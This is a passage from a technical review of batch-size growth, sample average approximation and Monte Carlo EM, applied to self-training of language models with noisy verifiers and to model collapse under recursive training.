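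In *Sample Size Selection in Optimization Methods for Machine Learning*, Byrd, Chin and colleagues (2011) prove this for batches of size $a^k$. Their count of gradient evaluations is of order $L/(\mu\varepsilon)$, provided that $a$ is at most $1/(1-\mu/4L)$, or 2.6% growth per step in the running example. They compare this with a published bound for stochastic gradient descent on one sample at a time, which also scales as $1/\varepsilon$ but is larger by a factor of roughly $L/\mu$.

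No schedule can improve on $1/\varepsilon$ in this setting. Pasupathy, Glynn and colleagues (2018), in *On Sampling Rates in Simulation-Based Recursions*, prove a lower limit for a broad class of methods that replace an exact quantity with a simulated estimate at each step. The last step's estimate has an error of about $1/\sqrt{n_k}$, where the last batch size $n_k$ cannot exceed the total number of samples $W$. The distance to the optimum therefore cannot shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{W}$. Near the minimum of a smooth, bowl-shaped objective, the gap is proportional to the square of the distance, so it cannot shrink faster than $1/W$.

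Pasupathy and colleagues also show that the batch must grow at least geometrically to reach this limit. With a batch proportional to $k$, for example, the gap falls as $1/k$ while the total number of samples grows as $k^2$, so making the gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples instead of ten times as many.

Efficient batch growth also has an upper limit, which depends on how fast the underlying method converges. If the noiseless method multiplies the distance to the optimum by $\ell$ at each step, and the sampling error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the efficient growth factors lie between 1 and $1/\ell^2$. In the running example $\ell^2$ is 0.9, so the limit is about 11% per step. Growth of 20% is wasteful because the bound falls by at most 10% a step. Growth of 10% is efficient, but the constant is large. The constant is smallest at a growth rate of about 5.4%.

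The batch can grow faster when the underlying method converges faster. Pasupathy and colleagues find that some methods that use curvature information can reach the best rate with any geometric schedule, and with faster-than-geometric growth up to a threshold. If the noiseless method converges more slowly than linearly, no schedule reaches the best rate.

The $1/\varepsilon$ scaling of total work also depends on the loss being smooth. *Adaptive Sequential SAA for Solving Two-Stage Stochastic Linear Programs* (Pasupathy and Song, 2020) studies planning problems with one decision before a random event and another after it, where the objective has kinks. Its algorithm draws a larger sample in each iteration, solves the resulting problem approximately, and starts the next iteration from that solution. At best, the total work is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, so each additional digit of accuracy takes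 a hundred times as much work.

### When strong convexity fails

Friedlander and Schmidt also drop strong convexity and assume only that the loss is convex. Exact gradient descent then reduces the gap as $1/k$, and ordinary stochastic gradient descent as $1/\sqrt{k}$. Their Theorem 2.6 recovers the $1/k$ rate for the average of the iterates if

$$\sum_{k=0}^\infty \|e_k\| < \infty.$$

The lengths of the errors must have a finite sum, which is a stricter condition than their squares having a finite sum. Curvature pulls the parameters back after a bad step when the objective is strongly convex, but nothing pulls them back on a flat stretch, so displacements can accumulate there. Sampling errors have a typical length of $1/\sqrt{n_k}$, so the batch must grow faster than $k^2$. If the batch grew in proportion to $k^{1.5}$, the squared errors would have a finite sum but their lengths would not.

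This guarantee requires many samples. If the batch grows slightly faster than $k^2$, the total number of samples grows slightly faster than $k^3$. Cutting the guaranteed gap by a factor of ten therefore takes ten times as many steps and more than a thousand times as many samples. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs a hundred times as many of each. The growing batch again reduces the number of steps, but here it may well use more samples than necessary.

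A language model's policy is probably closer to this case than to the strongly convex one. In the simplified one-prompt setting, where the gradient is at least as long as the gap times the probability $p$ of the best answer, a noiseless step of size $1/L$ reduces the gap by at least

$$\frac{1}{2L}\,p^2\,[f(x_k)-f(x_*)]^2.$$

If each step reduces the gap by an amount proportional to its square, and $p$ stays away from zero, the gap shrinks at a rate of $1/k$. A batch that grows geometrically would soon outpace that guarantee. Convergence doesn't require such growth either, since Mei and colleagues proved that one sample per step is enough in this setting.

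### Finite data and the hybrid method in practice

The number of evaluations grows as $1/\varepsilon$ under the assumption that the supply of samples is unlimited. With a finite set of $M$ measurements, the squared error is proportional to $(1-n/M)/n$ and disappears when the batch size $n$ reaches $M$. Each step then uses $M$ evaluations and follows the exact gradient, so the number of remaining evaluations grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

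Random selection is important for keeping the early batches small. Friedlander and Schmidt also bound the squared error for any way of choosing the batch, and this worst-case bound scales with $(1-n/M)^2$. If $M = 10{,}000$ and the factor multiplying the error must fall to 0.01, random sampling needs 99 measurements, while the worst-case bound requires 9,000.

If a self-training run uses all 10,000 of its prompts at every step and draws eight outputs for each, the choice of prompts adds no noise. The choice of outputs still does, because the eight are only a sample of those the policy could produce. Only drawing more outputs per prompt will reduce this noise.

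Friedlander and Schmidt tested their hybrid method on five data-fitting problems. They compared it with a deterministic method that used all the data at every step, and with a stochastic method that used one measurement at a time and a constant step size. On four of the problems the hybrid batch started at one and followed the rule

$$n_{k+1} = \lceil \min\{1.1\,n_k + 1,\ M\} \rceil.$$

The largest data set in the tests was 92,189 emails from the Enron investigation, which the model had to classify as spam or not. On this set the rule reaches the full batch after about 90 steps, or the equivalent of roughly ten passes through the data. The hybrid method made rapid early progress, like the stochastic method, and then kept improving steadily, like the deterministic one. The results for recognizing handwritten digits were similar.

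The difference was visible in an image-denoising task. After two passes through the data, the deterministic method did poorly, and the stochastic and hybrid methods did much better. After five, the hybrid result was nearly indistinguishable from the true solution, while the other two still had obvious errors.

The last problem was to reconstruct underground structures from 101 seismic sources. Its loss is not convex, so the theorems do not apply, and Friedlander and Schmidt added only one source per step. The hybrid method was clearly ahead of the deterministic one after 20 passes, but the best runs of all three methods were close together after 60.

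These results support the theory, but they do not isolate the effect of the batch. The hybrid method also estimated the curvature of the loss and searched for a good step length, while the stochastic method did neither. However, the plots for the spam problem favor the stochastic method by showing it only at its three best step sizes, which a practitioner would not know beforehand.

### Choosing the batch size during the run

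A preset schedule requires some idea of how fast the optimizer will converge. Byrd and colleagues propose measuring the noise instead. Their rule, now usually called the *norm test*, keeps the batch if

$$\frac{\|\mathrm{Var}_{i\in S}(\nabla \ell_i)\|_1}{|S|} \le \theta^2\,\|g_S\|^2,$$

where $S$ is the current batch, $\nabla\ell_i$ is the gradient from one sample, $g_S$ is the average gradient over the batch, and $\theta$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The left side estimates the expected squared error of $g_S$. If the condition fails, the algorithm enlarges the batch to

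$$|\hat S| = \frac{\|\mathrm{Var}_{i\in S}(\nabla \ell_i)\|_1}{\theta^2\,\|g_S\|^2}.$$

With a total variance of 1 and $\theta = 0.5$, the batch needs 100 samples when the gradient has length 0.2 and 10,000 when it has length 0.02.

The smoothness inequality implies that if the expected squared error is at most $\theta^2$ times the squared length of the true gradient, each step of size $1/L$ shrinks the expected gap by a fraction of at least $(1-\theta^2)\mu/L$. With $\theta = 0.5$, the guaranteed rate is three quarters of the noiseless one. In practice the algorithm can only compare the error with the sampled gradient, so an unlucky batch can pass the test when it should fail. For this reason Byrd and colleagues analyze the total computation for a batch size that grows geometrically on a preset schedule, not for one chosen by the test.

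They tried the test on a speech-recognition problem from Google with 168,776 training points, starting with 1% of the data and using $\theta = 0.5$. The growing batch used the data more efficiently than fixed batches of 5% or 100%. It reached the full set after 17 iterations, when the model's score was 0.123, compared with an optimum of 0.136. The noise estimate was accurate at first, at 0.042 against a true squared error of 0.040. By the last iteration, the estimate had fallen to about an eighth of the true value, so the test was becoming too lenient when precision mattered most.

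*AdAdaGrad* (2024) extends the test to optimizers that rescale their steps using past gradients. It also describes the common shortcut of using the current batch's statistics to choose the size of the next one, without rechecking. The test does not guarantee geometric growth, so *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* describes a backup rule that enlarges the batch whenever it falls behind a preset geometric sequence.

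*Adaptive Sampling Strategies for Stochastic Optimization* (2017) introduces the inner product test as an alternative to the norm test. It focuses on whether the sampled gradient points downhill rather than on its whole error. In the paper's experiments, the new test increased the batch more gradually and was more efficient. But *On the equivalence of different adaptive batch size selection strategies* (2021) argues that the two kinds of test are equivalent in theory, in the computation required and the convergence rate. The practical advantage may therefore come from constants, such as the choice of $\theta$.

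All these tests measure how much the samples vary, so they can't detect a mistake that the verifier makes identically on every sample. As the policy approaches the answer the verifier scores highest, the measured gradient shrinks and the norm test requires larger batches. If that answer is wrong, the run uses more and more samples to converge on it more precisely.

### Monte Carlo EM

Among classical methods, filtered self-training is closer to expectation-maximization (EM) than to gradient descent. EM fits a statistical model when part of the data is missing. It averages the log-likelihood over the possible missing values, using the current parameters to weight them, then finds the parameters that maximize this average, and repeats. In 1990, Greg Wei and Martin Tanner introduced *Monte Carlo EM* for cases where the average has no formula. It uses an average over $m$ randomly drawn values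 instead.

In a loop like STaR, the missing data are the reasoning steps between a question and its known answer, and the rationales that pass the filter are the Monte Carlo sample.

Neath (2012) explains in *On Convergence Properties of the Monte Carlo EM Algorithm* that the algorithm has no chance of converging in the usual sense if $m$ stays fixed, because each round adds new sampling error. A 1995 theorem by Kung-Sik Chan and Johannes Ledolter shows that if the fixed $m$ is large enough, a run that starts close enough to a maximum will, with high probability, come arbitrarily near it at some point. But the run may not stay there, and you cannot tell from the output when it has arrived.

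Neath considers a 2003 result by Gersende Fort and Éric Moulines the strongest available. Their main condition on the sample sizes $m_t$ is

$$\sum_{t=0}^\infty \frac{1}{m_t} < \infty.$$

A sample size proportional to the round number $t$ does not satisfy this condition, but one that grows as $t^2$ or geometrically does. The algorithm then converges with probability one to the set of points where the likelihood has zero slope, though not necessarily to the likelihood's maximum. The proof also requires a restart whenever the parameters leave a permitted region, which expands after each restart, and it covers only a family of relatively simple statistical models. Language models are outside that family, and fine-tuning rarely maximizes its objective exactly, so the condition is at best a guide for self-training.

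Exact EM converges linearly at best, which suggests that the sample should grow geometrically here too. With only a handful of rounds, though, the benefit is modest, and conditions on infinite sums are of little use. Suppose four rounds share 15,000 accepted outputs, and each exact round would halve the distance to the optimum. Using 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 outputs leaves about a third less noise variance at the end than using 3,750 every time.

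Statisticians have also developed automatic rules for choosing the sample size in Monte Carlo EM, and some could carry over to self-training. James Booth and James Hobert (1999) compute a confidence region for the update that exact EM would have made. If the old parameters lie inside the region, the round has produced no detectable change, so the next round uses a larger sample. Brian Caffo, Wolfgang Jank and Galin Jones (2005) instead keep adding samples within a round until they are confident that the update increases the likelihood. A confidence region over billions of parameters is impractical for a language model, but it is practical to test whether the new model beats the old one on fresh prompts.

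*Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2025) applies Monte Carlo EM to language models. The missing data are "principles", short statements of how to improve a first answer. The model sees a reference answer as a hint, proposes several principles and revises its answer according to each. The algorithm keeps the revision closest to the reference, provided it improves on the first answer, and fine-tunes the model on the result. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters improved their win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, by 8 to 10 percentage points over several rounds before levelling off. The theory predicts a plateau when sampling error persists, but exact EM also plateaus when it reaches a maximum, so the cause here is unclear.

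### Batch growth in language-model training

Growing batches are well supported in optimization, but fixed batches are a strong alternative in deep learning. *Fast Unconstrained Optimization via Hessian Averaging and Adaptive Gradient Sampling Methods* (2024) combines a norm test with a geometric schedule in its theory. It also notes that fixed-batch methods perform well in practice on large problems, and its experiments also include fixed-batch versions that adjust the step size over time.

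Li and colleagues found that the measured GRPO gradient is mostly noise, which suggests that applying the norm test would enlarge the batch repeatedly. When noise dominates, the two sides of the test differ only by the factor $\theta^2$, so with $\theta = 0.5$ the rule would quadruple the batch. The measured gradient would then be about half as long, and the rule would quadruple the batch again. A run that started at 64 prompts would move to roughly 256, then 1,024, then 4,096, and would stop growing only once the noise variance fell to a third of the true gradient's squared length.

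This may not save any outputs. In the same experiments, batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts were about equally efficient per output when the learning rate was scaled suitably. Batch size stayed fixed during each run, but if the result carries over, the main reason to enlarge the batch in self-training is to finish in fewer steps.

Some training loops get more training samples as the policy improves, without an explicit schedule. In filtered fine-tuning, a policy whose success rate rises from 25% to 99% produces about four times as many accepted outputs from the same number of attempts. That growth stops when the success rate reaches 100%, so it cannot satisfy Fort and Moulines's condition by itself.

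DAPO increases its sampling much more because it replaces groups whose verdicts all agree. With eight outputs per prompt and a success rate of 25%, about 90% of groups contain both right and wrong answers, so filling a batch of 16 useful groups requires sampling about 18. At a success rate of 99%, only 8% of groups are mixed, and the same batch requires sampling about 207. DAPO then generates over eleven times as many outputs per step, but each update still uses 16 groups.

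## What happens when a round is trained to the end on one fixed sample?

Growing-batch schedules rely on new samples at every step, but filtered methods such as STaR and ReST train for many steps on one stored pool before generating more.

Reusing a sample turns its noise into a bias, because every step repeats the same error. In the earlier parabola example, the expected gap is about 0.0026 with a fresh sample of 100 draws at every step, and 0.05 with one fixed sample of 100. But fresh sampling also uses more data, 5,000 draws over 50 steps. A fixed sample of 5,000 would have a gap of only 0.001.

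### Sample average approximation

Operations researchers call the stored-sample approach *sample average approximation* (SAA). The aim is to find the decision $x$ that minimizes an expected cost $g(x) = \mathbb{E}[G(x,\xi)]$, where $\xi$ is a random input. SAA draws $N$ values of $\xi$, keeps them, and minimizes

$$\hat g_N(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N G(x,\xi_j)$$

with any ordinary optimizer. In self-training, $x$ would be the model's parameters, and each $\xi_j$ would be a prompt with a stored output and verdict.

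Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling-Based Methods for Stochastic Optimization*, illustrate sample average approximation (SAA) with a seller who must choose a stock level before knowing the demand. Each unit costs 5, sells for 6, and is worth 1 if unsold. If demand follows an exponential distribution with mean 10, the best stock level is 2.23. In one run, SAA gave 1.46 from ten simulated demands and 2.02 from 270. Over 1,000 samples of 270 demands each, the answers averaged 2.24 with a standard deviation of 0.31.

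SAA is *consistent* if its solutions approach the true optimum as $N$ grows. For any fixed $x$, the law of large numbers guarantees that $\hat g_N(x)$ approaches $g(x)$. This doesn't guarantee consistency, because the optimizer chooses $x$ after seeing the sample. Under some mild technical assumptions, *uniform* convergence is sufficient, meaning that for large $N$ the error is small for every possible $x$ at once. Uniform convergence holds, for example, when $G$ is convex and continuous in $x$ and the permitted decisions form a closed, bounded, convex set.

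A language model that can memorize its training set may violate this condition. For any sample of $N$ questions, some policy memorizes those $N$ answers and gets every other question wrong. It scores perfectly on the sample however large $N$ is, but its true score is close to zero if there are unlimited questions.

The theorem also assumes that the optimizer finds the global minimum of $\hat g_N$. Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan cite a nonconvex example in which a local minimum of the sampled problem converges to a point that is not a local minimum of the true problem.

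### How quickly the error shrinks

For smooth problems, the error in the solution is of order $1/\sqrt N$. More precisely, if $x^*$ is the only optimum, lies inside the permitted region, and $g$ curves upward in every direction there, then under mild further conditions

$$\sqrt N\,(\hat x_N - x^*) \to \mathrm{Normal}(0,\ H^{-1}\Psi H^{-1}),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $g$ at $x^*$ and $\Psi$ is the covariance of the gradient from a single sample. One more digit of accuracy therefore takes a hundred times as many samples. The gap in cost is proportional to the squared distance, so it shrinks as $1/N$, as in the growing-batch results. Shapiro (2003), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Approach to Stochastic Programming*, notes that stochastic gradient methods with the best possible step sizes converge at the same rate. Storing the sample removes the need to know those step sizes.

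The error can shrink much faster when there are finitely many options, such as ten saved checkpoints of a model. Kleywegt and Shapiro prove in *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization* that the probability of choosing a suboptimal option then falls exponentially with $N$. SAA can choose wrongly only if some option's sample average is off by at least half the difference between the best and second-best options. If the costs do not have heavy tails, the probability of such a large error falls exponentially for each option, and so does the sum of these probabilities over finitely many options.

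Shapiro gives a sample size, from joint work with Kleywegt and Tito Homem-de-Mello, that is enough to find an option within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability $1-\alpha$:

$$N \ge \frac{3\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|X|}{\alpha}.$$

Here $|X|$ is the number of options and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of the difference in objective value between a best option and one that is worse by more than $\varepsilon$. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint keeps this variance low, because many prompts are easy or hard for all of them. If the best checkpoint and each other checkpoint get different verdicts on 10% of prompts, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.1. Finding a checkpoint within 5 percentage points of the best, with 95% probability, then takes 636 prompts for ten checkpoints and about 2,000 for a million. Shapiro considers the bound too conservative for practical use, but it shows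 how slowly the required sample grows with the number of options.

For continuous parameters, the corresponding bound on the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of parameters. With eight billion parameters it would call for trillions of samples, so it is not useful for a language model. *Metric Entropy-Free Sample Complexity Bounds for Sample Average Approximation* (Liu and Tong, 2024) gives a bound that grows much more slowly with the number of parameters, but only for convex problems.

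Having few options doesn't guarantee that a small sample is enough. Kleywegt and Shapiro give a three-option problem in which a rare event, with probability $1/(k+1)$, brings losses and gains proportional to $k$. The best choice is the option the event doesn't affect. But if the event is missing from the sample, SAA chooses the option that does well in ordinary conditions, and if the event appears even once, SAA chooses the option that gains from it. With $k = 1{,}000$, every sample of 500 or fewer leads to a wrong choice, so repeating SAA on new samples of that size would never help.

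SAA can also solve continuous problems exactly if the optimum is *sharp*, meaning that the cost rises at least in proportion to the distance from it, as at the bottom of a V. Shapiro and Homem-de-Mello, in *On Rate of Convergence of Optimal Solutions of Monte Carlo Approximations*, show that for convex costs with a sharp optimum, SAA finds the exact solution once the sample is large enough. When the costs are also piecewise linear and there are finitely many scenarios, the probability of not finding it falls exponentially with the sample size.

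Their example is the search for a median, the point that minimizes the average distance to a random number. If the number is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, the median of 100 draws is exactly 0 with probability above 99.9%. If the number can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the average distance is smooth at its minimum, and the sample median is typically off by about 0.1.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

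SAA's solution may be good, but its score on the stored sample is too optimistic on average. Let $s(\pi)$ be the true score of policy $\pi$, $\hat s_N(\pi)$ its score on the sample, and $\pi^*$ the best policy. The proof takes two lines:

$$\max_\pi \hat s_N(\pi) \ \ge\ \hat s_N(\pi^*) \quad \text{for every sample, so}$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_\pi \hat s_N(\pi)\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\hat s_N(\pi^*)\big] \ =\ s(\pi^*).$$

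Suppose ten policies each have a true success rate of 50%, and each answers a different set of 100 problems. The standard error of each measured rate is 5 percentage points. The largest of ten independent normal errors averages 1.54 standard errors, so the best-scoring policy will measure about 57.7% on average. An engineer who compared that with the previous round's 50% would wrongly conclude that the policy had improved. With 10,000 problems per policy, the average overestimate would shrink from 7.7 points to 0.77.

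*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) introduced this effect to decision analysis. The forum entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest case, in which the option with the highest estimate among three equally good ones looks 0.85 standard errors better than it is. The effect is weaker when one option is clearly the best, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm with revised simulations in a correction to the paper. Similarly, SAA's bias falls as $1/\sqrt N$ when several solutions are tied, but faster when the optimum is unique.

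Gradient training on a stored pool also selects a winner, but from a much larger set of policies, so the reward on that pool is a poor measure of progress. Kleywegt and Shapiro correct for this by scoring the chosen solution again on a larger, fresh sample. This removes the selection bias and usually takes little extra computation, because evaluating a solution is much easier than finding it. Rescoring doesn't expose the verifier's systematic errors, though, because the same verifier scores the fresh sample.

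### Solving small samples roughly

Finding the exact minimum of $\hat g_N$ wastes computation when that minimum is some distance from the right answer. Huifen Chen and Bruce Schmeiser's *retrospective approximation* instead starts with a small sample and optimizes only until the optimization error is about as large as the sampling error. It then draws a larger sample, continues from the last solution, and repeats. Pasupathy and Song's version estimates the sampling error during the run and uses that estimate to set the optimization tolerance.

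Training on progressively larger samples can take far fewer gradient evaluations than training on one large sample throughout. With curvature 0.1 and a variance of 1 per sample, minimizing over $N$ stored samples leaves an expected gap of $5/N$. Suppose each pass through a sample removes 10% of the remaining gap on that sample. Starting from a gap of 1, training on a single pool of 5,000 takes 66 passes, or 330,000 gradient evaluations, to reduce the optimization error to 0.001. Training in stages takes 23 passes over 50 samples, 29 over a new set of 500, and 29 over a new set of 5,000. The later stages each need a few extra passes because a new sample has a different minimizer. The total is about 161,000 evaluations, roughly half as many, but the stages use 550 more samples.

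Later samples can also include the earlier ones. This reduces the amount of new data to generate, but Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan point out that independent samples lower the risk of repeatedly using an unrepresentative set.

Kleywegt and Shapiro suggest a rule for when to move to a larger sample. The algorithm solves many independent problems of the same size and keeps the best solution so far. If 50 in a row bring no improvement, a uniform prior implies a 95% probability that the next attempt's chance of improvement is below 5.7%. At that point it makes sense to enlarge the sample or stop.

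Johannes Royset and Roberto Szechtman study how to divide a fixed budget between sampling and optimizing in *Optimal Budget Allocation for Sample Average Approximation*. The best division depends on how fast the optimizer converges. If each pass removes a constant fraction of the error, the number of passes needs to grow only logarithmically with the budget, and nearly all of a larger budget should go to more samples. If the optimizer's error instead falls as $1/k$ after $k$ passes, matching it to a sampling error of $1/\sqrt N$ requires $N$ to grow as $k^2$. Reducing the error by a factor of ten then takes ten times as many passes over a hundred times as many samples, or a thousand times the budget. This calculation leaves out the computation needed to generate the samples. In self-training, generating outputs takes a lot of computation, so more passes over a smaller pool may be better.

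### Fresh and stored verdicts

The difference between fresh and stored samples also applies to the verifier's random errors. Suppose a verifier reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, and training visits each output 20 times. If the verifier judges the output again at each visit, a correct output passes about 18 times and a wrong one about twice. If it judges each output only once and training reuses that verdict, about one in ten wrong outputs passes all 20 times.

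The two procedures give the same signal when averaged over many outputs. A low-capacity model, which has to treat similar outputs alike, would learn about the same thing from both. But a flexible model can learn each stored verdict separately, including the mistakes. Those mistakes are part of the objective, so additional passes help the model fit them. More prompts can dilute their influence, and judging the same outputs several times can average them out if the errors are random.

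Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested fresh verifier noise. They used GRPO to train models on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and rewarded a program for the share of tests it passed. Each step used 48 problems and 16 outputs per problem. Over 260 steps, they trained on each problem about 33 times and redrew the noise each time. If they had drawn the noise once and reused it, flipping the rewards for whole problems at a 10% rate would have reversed the rewards for the same problems, about 37 of them, on every visit.

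The experiment compared four ways of flipping 10% of the test results. The table shows the final score on 90 validation problems, graded with the correct test results. The number of training runs is in parentheses.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean verifier) | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| All tests for all 16 outputs | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test, for all 16 outputs | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
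| All tests for one output | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| One test for one output | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

Flips that affected the whole group did less damage than flips that affected individual outputs, although several entries come from only one or two runs.

Whole-group flips are mild for a simple algebraic reason. They change each reward from $r_i$ to $1-r_i$, which reverses every advantage without changing its size. If the flip has probability $p$, the expected advantage is

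$$(1-p)A_i - pA_i = (1-2p)A_i.$$

At 10% noise, the average signal still points in the right direction with 80% of its strength, though GRPO's clipping makes this inexact. Each problem also has about 30 visits with correct rewards to counter the three or so with reversed rewards.

Flipping the verdicts on individual outputs changes the ranking within a group. When each of 16 outputs has a 10% chance of a flipped verdict, only about 19% of groups have no errors. The damage may be worst on problems the policy has already solved. If all 16 programs are correct, a whole-group flip gives them all the same wrong reward, so the advantages are still zero. Flipping the verdict on just one of them gives that correct program an advantage of −3.87. As the policy improves, more groups contain only correct programs. This is my explanation of the pattern, and Plesner and colleagues did not test it.

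They also varied the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B. Clean runs scored 0.890, averaged over two late evaluations. The average loss was less than 1 percentage point at flip rates up to 20%, though the confidence intervals include losses of a few points. At 30%, the loss was 2 points. Performance fell sharply at higher rates. The best score during training averaged 0.900 for clean runs, 0.817 at 40% and 0.599 at 50%. The untrained model scored 0.487. Some learning was possible even at 50% because outputs without a code block still received their usual penalty. In a smaller test on multiple-choice science questions, with one run per setting, the best scores were 0.600 without noise and 0.603 with 30% noise.

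Another sweep varied the false positive and false negative rates separately, but it could not show which type of error is worse. The noise again affected whole groups, and either type of error alone erased the signal by making all the rewards in a group identical. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from the effect of the format penalty.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with judging models that predicted the test results. The judges ran at temperature zero, which normally makes a model give the same verdict on the same input, so their mistakes would tend to recur. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 early in training and fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. The judges differed in both how often they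 erred and the pattern of their errors, and each result comes from a single run, so recurring errors are only one possible explanation for the different outcomes.

### Evidence from wrong answer keys

No published experiment seems to flip the same share of verdicts in two otherwise identical runs, storing the flips in one and redrawing them in the other. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) flips the verdict on each output independently, so it also studies fresh noise. The nearest evidence on stored errors comes from training with wrong answer keys. The policy generates new outputs each time it returns to a problem, but the same wrong answer earns the reward every time.

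Results differ on how many wrong answer keys training can tolerate. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) altered keys at random, for instance by adding or subtracting a number up to 10. Training still worked well with 60% of the keys wrong, but with 90% wrong it did worse than training on a single problem with a correct key. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, with no safe threshold. With every key wrong, accuracy was 8.6 percentage points lower on MATH-500 and 11.4 lower on the harder AIME problems.

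*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong keys that the policy sometimes matches from wrong keys it never matches. This distinction could explain much of the disagreement, because only the first kind can reinforce a mistake. If the key for 123 × 456 is 56,081 and the policy never gives that answer, all its outputs fail and GRPO learns nothing from the problem. If the key is 49,200, a wrong answer the policy sometimes gives, each visit can make that mistake more likely. The random alterations probably created many harmless keys, whereas, according to Gupta and Joshi, the study that found steady damage took its wrong keys from a model's own wrong answers.

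*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also used reachable mistakes, replacing correct answer keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Most combinations of model and subject stayed close to clean performance with up to 30% of the keys wrong. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on mathematics and science, but degraded at 50% on graph problems. For a Llama model training on mathematics, the reward curves were nearly identical whatever the share of wrong keys. If the model had kept giving correct answers, its reward would have fallen as more keys became wrong, so it must have learned the wrong answers. A flexible model trained on a stored sample can be expected to fit the errors in this way, which is why a high training reward is not evidence that the noise has averaged out.

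### The assumption behind SAA

SAA's guarantees assume that the distribution of $\xi$ does not depend on $x$, as Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan state when they define the problem. The seller's choice of stock does not change how many customers arrive, so a stored sample of demand is equally relevant to every stock level. Prompts from a fixed data set also meet this condition, but outputs do not, because the policy generates them. As training changes the policy, the stored pool becomes less representative of what the model now produces.

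## What changes when the model produces its own training data?

In a self-training loop, one round's errors change the policy, which then generates the next round's data. This effect is easiest to see without a verifier, when a model repeatedly trains on everything it generates.

### Refitting without a verifier

Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, analyze a model with a single parameter. The real data follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean $\theta^*$. The first model estimates the mean from $n$ real samples. It then generates $n_1$ samples around its own estimate, the second model takes the average of those as its estimate, and so on. Each new estimate equals the previous one on average, so the expected estimate stays at $\theta^*$ forever. But every round adds an independent error, and after $T$ fits the variance is

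$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_T) = \frac{1}{n} + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{1}{n_t}.$$

With 100 samples in every round, the variance is 0.01 after the first fit, 0.1 after ten and 1 after a hundred, and it keeps growing without limit.

In the optimization problems of the earlier sections, each step multiplies old errors by $1-\mu/L$, so they fade. Here the multiplier is exactly 1. The total error stays finite if the batch grows fast enough for the terms $1/n_t$ to have a finite sum, but larger batches cannot remove existing errors. If the batch doubles every round, the variance approaches $2/n$, twice that of the first model. If every batch after the first were infinitely large, the variance would stay at $1/n$, because each model would copy its predecessor perfectly, including its errors.

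Fort and Moulines's condition for Monte Carlo EM has the same form but gives a stronger result, because EM uses the observed data in every round, and those data pull the parameters toward a maximum of the likelihood. This loop uses the real data only in the first fit.

The batch must grow even faster if the fitting procedure is biased. Xu and colleagues add $1/\sqrt{n_t}$ to every estimate, always in the same direction. These shifts accumulate instead of partly cancelling, so the batch must grow faster than $t^2$ to keep the error bounded. A rate such as $t^{1.1}$ is enough for the unbiased average.

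### How rare outputs disappear

Suppose 1% of a model's solutions to a problem use an unusual method. A sample of 100 solutions contains none of these with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. In a GRPO group of eight, the probability is 92%. If the next model exactly matches the proportions in a sample that lacks the method, it gives the method a probability of zero and can never produce it again. A perfect verifier would not prevent this when the usual and unusual methods are both correct, because it accepts both regardless of their proportions.

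Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculate how long a rare output survives recursive training. By their formula, a method that makes up 1% of the original data has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds of 100 samples. With 1,000 samples per round, the chance is about 82% after ten rounds and 18% after a hundred. An output's survival time is roughly proportional to the number of copies of it in the original data.

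Eventually the loop settles on one method, with a 1% chance that it is the rare one. The expected share of the rare method is therefore still 1%, even though 99 out of 100 loops have lost it.

The spread of a normal distribution behaves similarly. Xu and colleagues simulated 10,000 loops that re-estimated the variance from 100 samples per round, starting from a true value of 1. The variance was below 0.05 in about 10% of the loops after 100 rounds and in over 70% after 500, when the largest variance was above 10,000. In theory, the average variance stays at 1 throughout, but a few extreme loops account for most of it. When a loop re-estimates both the mean and the variance, the mean moves less and less as the spread shrinks, and eventually stops at a random value.

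A language model does not lose outputs this completely, because it gives every text at least a tiny probability, and what it learns from other problems can help preserve a method. STaR also restarts from the original pretrained model each round, which probably restores some of what the last round lost. But if a round draws a thousand outputs, a method with a probability of one in a billion is effectively lost, because it will almost certainly not be sampled.

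### Model collapse

The best-known paper on this subject is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). It defines model collapse as a process in which generated data pollute the training set of the next generation of models. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare events. In late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and usually vary much less. Shumailov and colleagues prove that when each generation fits a normal distribution to a fixed number of samples from the previous generation's distribution, the variance goes to zero with probability one, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

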